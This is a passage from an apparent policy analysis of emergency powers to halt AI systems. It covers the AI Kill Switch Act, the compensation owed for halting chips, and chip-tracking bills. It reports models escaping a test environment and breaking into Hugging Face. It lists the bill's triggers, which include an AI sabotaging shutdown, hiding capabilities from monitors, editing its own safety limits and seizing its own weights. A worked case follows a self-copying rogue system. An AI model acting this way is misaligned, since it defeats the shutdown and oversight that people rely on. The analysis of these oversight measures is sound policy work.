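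That owner might instead sue the American chip maker in the owner's own country. A court in Germany or Japan need not accept an American liability shield as a defence, and the chip maker might have assets there that the owner could seize. Sending a stop command to foreign-owned chips could therefore be riskier for the chip maker than sending one to chips in Virginia.

### What a three-day halt would cost

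If all 40,000 accelerators in the worked case stop for 72 hours, and each would have rented for $3 an hour, the lost rent is $8.64 million. At $2 an hour, it is $5.76 million.

| Accelerators | Rent lost at $3 an hour | Owner's prospects of compensation for an ordinary shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 in the United States, US owner | $5.40 million | Poor, because of the gold-mine case |
| 10,000 abroad, US owner | $2.16 million | Poor, and negligence claims probably unavailable |
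| 5,000 abroad, foreign owner | $1.08 million | Very poor without strong American connections |

If federal officers took possession of the domestic site, its owner could claim the reasonable value of using the machines for three days. This would be at most close to the $5.4 million in rent, and the government would argue for much less, because a machine running an uncontrolled AI system has little rental value when no sensible customer would rent it. If engineers later found that 4,000 of the domestic machines had never been infected, the owner's claim would be strongest for those machines, which were worth $864,000 in rent.

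The losses that follow a halt could be larger than the rent lost during it. If customers renting a tenth of the 25,000 domestic chips left, and those 2,500 chips went unrented for 30 days, the owner would lose another $5.4 million. Even when the government has taken property, it generally does not have to pay for lost customers or future profits. The Supreme Court made a partial exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), after the army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years and left its owner unable to serve its regular customers. A chip owner would have a much weaker case for that exception after a halt of three days.

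The operator would also have to pay staff while the machines were idle, inspect the hardware and repeat any training done since the last saved copy of a model. Its customers would have their own losses and little chance of recovering them from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, including steel that a customer had contracted to buy. The Supreme Court held that the government had made the customer's contract impossible to perform but had not taken it.

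Insurance may not cover the losses either, since many business-interruption policies pay only after physical damage to property. Congress could compensate owners after a halt, but bills to pay the gold-mine owners failed in the 1940s, and in 1952 Congress gave them only more time to sue.

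## Bills that would create an express halt power

Congress could settle many of the arguments over words such as "allocate" and "export" by expressly authorizing officials to order the shutdown of an AI system. The leading proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

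Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors also had the June 2026 order to Anthropic in mind. They complained in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Lieu wrote in an opinion article that officials had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

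### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would cover an AI system if its developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2 an hour per accelerator, $100 million buys 50 million accelerator-hours, or 25,000 accelerators running for about 83 days.

The bill covers a company only if it operates such a system, or a product built on one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

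These conditions exclude a start-up with a powerful model and few customers, and a company that trains a model only for its own use. A developer that only publishes its model's weights for others to download may also be excluded. But a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could qualify if it earned enough from those sales.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for national security, and how developers release their weights. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

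### The duty to keep a working off switch

Also within 90 days, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. CISA would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

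The company would carry out any shutdown itself. The bill would not give DHS its own switch or direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency.

Requiring the off switch in advance avoids the dispute, under IEEPA and the DPA, over whether officials can order a company to build one.

### When officials could order a shutdown

DHS could issue an emergency order after any of these events, which the bill calls covered incidents:

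- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets unauthorized access to its own weights.

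None of these triggers requires a foreign actor, a war or a declared national emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would determine whether an incident had occurred after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Officials could not act on a prediction alone, but the loss-of-control trigger applies so early that they would seldom have to wait for serious damage.

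The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had finished. CISA would check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

The incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Officials could argue that controlled testing ended when the models entered another company's systems. OpenAI could answer that the words "other structured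 testing" do not require a controlled environment. The sponsors claim that their bill addresses this breach, so they should rewrite the clause.

Officials might also learn of an escape too late. A company would have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, and a system that copies itself could spread widely in that time. DHS could act before receiving the report, but only if it learned of the escape another way.

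### Penalties, review and liability

A company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for ignoring the bill's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that rents out 25,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each takes in $1.2 million a day, so the $20 million penalty would be almost 17 times that. DHS could impose a penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but it could ask the Attorney General to sue as soon as it believed a violation was about to occur. The bill contains no criminal penalties.

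One clause could weaken these penalties in an emergency. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause makes no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose off switch failed could claim that it had 30 days to repair the switch.

Within 48 hours of the order, the company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The text does not require it to seek reconsideration first, so it could ask the court on the first day to suspend the order. Only the company under the order could file this petition, and a customer that lost access would need another legal basis to sue. The bill does not exempt DHS from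 the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges could examine the Secretary's reasons more closely than those for a BIS order.

The text sets no time limit on an emergency order. It also provides no compensation for the company and no protection from customers' lawsuits if it obeys. IEEPA and the DPA both protect companies that comply, so the new power would leave the recipient more exposed to lawsuits than either of those laws does. The company would have to rely on its contracts, as it would after a BIS letter.

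### Misuse and false assurance

The AI Kill Switch Act largely settles two of the three points that Klaassen and Frazier consider "dangerously unclear" about kill switches: who decides (the Secretary of Homeland Security) and what the order applies to (a covered company's AI system). The bill is much less clear about when a shutdown is justified. For example, a customer-service program that keeps offering unapproved discounts is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so officials could call it a loss of control. The main restraint would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

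Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is much more likely to misuse such a power than to use it to stop a rogue system. He is especially wary of a government kill switch for information technology, which he thinks raises First Amendment concerns.

The bill's text partly supports his worry. One of its examples of a loss-of-control scenario is a system that disobeys its "developer or operator" in a high-stakes setting. If the Pentagon ran Claude and Claude refused a military task, officials could argue that it had disobeyed its operator. Anthropic would reply that it had trained Claude to refuse such tasks, so the refusal was intended. The bill does not specify whose intention counts when the developer and the operator disagree. Congress could reduce this risk by excluding refusals that a developer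 had disclosed in advance.

Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to be safer. He doubts that officials could use the law quickly enough in an emergency. The June order to Anthropic is evidence against that doubt, since the company shut off two models within hours. But Anthropic controlled the servers, and a system that has escaped is harder to shut off. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that AI systems run in many data centres with backups, so they have no single off switch.

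Supporters reply that the ability to stop a system makes it easier to use. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares this ability to the brakes that let a car go fast. Lieu answers the charge that the bill would slow innovation by saying it would not dictate how companies build their models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that a kill switch may need to be mandatory. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that he wants the policy debate to cover how officials would verify that one works. The bill's audits begin only after an emergency order, so CISA would have to use its general power to investigate to test a switch beforehand.

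### Prospects in Congress and rival bills

As of 26 November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, and Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also endorsed the idea of a kill switch. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It might do better in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both houses and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate, figures that are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

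Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the subject instead. Kennedy's approach avoids the danger of government misuse but would do nothing if a company refused to stop a profitable system.

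Other bills take different approaches. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that officials could extend by another 30 days. The AI INSIGHT Act would help federal civilian agencies shut off AI agents on their own networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, but would not cover private data centres. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 23 September would go much further by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

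Some states are considering their own kill switches. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a panel of experts to study one, about two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one. Five days later, Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the AI systems the state buys, including consideration of a kill switch for some of them.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do to chips

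A shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act would stop an AI system but leave the chips available for other work, so it would cost the owner less than halting the hardware. DHS could also order a company to reduce the computing power available to its system.

The bill gives officials no clear power over chip makers. Its definition of an AI system includes hardware that "operates autonomously" by using AI, which might describe a robot but does not fit an accelerator that runs whatever software its owner loads. CISA could try to add chip makers or data-centre owners to the list of covered companies in its yearly updates. The added companies would object that Congress had authorized the agency only to adjust a definition of companies that sell AI services, not to regulate a different industry.

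A person running a stolen copy of a model would not be a covered company either, unless that person had customers and very large revenue. Officials could order the original developer to act, but the developer could not normally stop a copy on somebody else's machine. The duty to be able to "shut down" a system is not expressly limited to the developer's own servers, so CISA might try to require protections that stop a copied model from running elsewhere, such as encrypting the weights so that only approved machines could load them. The encryption would have to be in place before the theft, and it might fail if the thief also took the decryption key.

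### Location checks and the chip makers' objections

The Chip Security Act applies to the chips themselves, but its purpose is to find smuggled ones. The Commerce Department would choose among permitted methods, including inspections, company declarations, and location signals that a chip sends when it connects to a network. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that signals are the hardest method to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that they were also the cheapest. Rehman objects that the committee's text allows "periodic" inspections, since smugglers could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

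In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that of course the company could do the tracking, but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this, and Foster has an interest in the bill. But on 30 November the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, so it would now have trouble claiming that location checks are infeasible for data-centre chips.

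NVIDIA also questions the need for tracking. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of chips was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. Even if NVIDIA is right about smuggling, a location record would still help officials find infected machines in an emergency.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing this year is as part of the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries support adding chip restrictions to the final version. The Trump administration had commented on the chip proposals but not endorsed them by 11 November, according to The Korea Times. Two other proposals in the Senate's version, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

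On 16 November, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress and issued an interim rule against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA is carrying out the new rules on remote access and supports legislation that would explicitly authorise them. The pending Remote Access Security Act would provide that authority. The rule may help officials close foreign accounts, but it does not add an off switch to any chip.

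Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would matter much more for a halt. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. As with expiring keys, the effect would depend on how often the chip checked. A chip that checked only when it joined a network could keep running for months after officials withdrew its licence. NVIDIA would probably repeat its warning that anyone who seized such a system would control every chip in it. Congress would also have to decide who issues the licences and on what grounds they may refuse one.

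### The bills in the worked case

If the AI Kill Switch Act were law, officials could easily show that a trigger had been met in the worked case. A system that copies itself from machine to machine has probably gained unauthorized access to its own weights, which the bill lists as a loss of control. The Secretary could sign the order the same day. The number of chips affected would depend on whether their owners also ran or sold the AI system.

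| Accelerators | Owner runs or sells the system and meets the revenue test | Owner is only a victim of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 in the United States, US owner | DHS can order the owner to shut the system down | No power over the owner |
| 10,000 abroad, US owner | The order probably binds the company, whose staff abroad would carry it out | No power over the owner |
| 5,000 abroad, foreign owner | Possible on paper, but hard to enforce | No power over the owner |

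Suppose the developer owns the 25,000 domestic accelerators, earns more than $500 million a year from the system, and has lost control of copies on the other 15,000. An emergency order could stop the system on those 25,000. If the developer asked for reconsideration at the last moment and the Secretary took the full five days to answer, the order would have been in force for a week by then. The lost rent would be at most $8.4 million, and less if the developer could clean the accelerators and use them for other work. If the developer owned none of the 40,000 accelerators, the same order might stop its service to customers but leave every rogue copy running.

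The Chip Security Act could help officials find the 15,000 accelerators abroad if their maker exported them after the location requirement took effect. Only a licence check like the one Foster proposes could stop those chips without their owners' help, and the chips would need to have it before the emergency.
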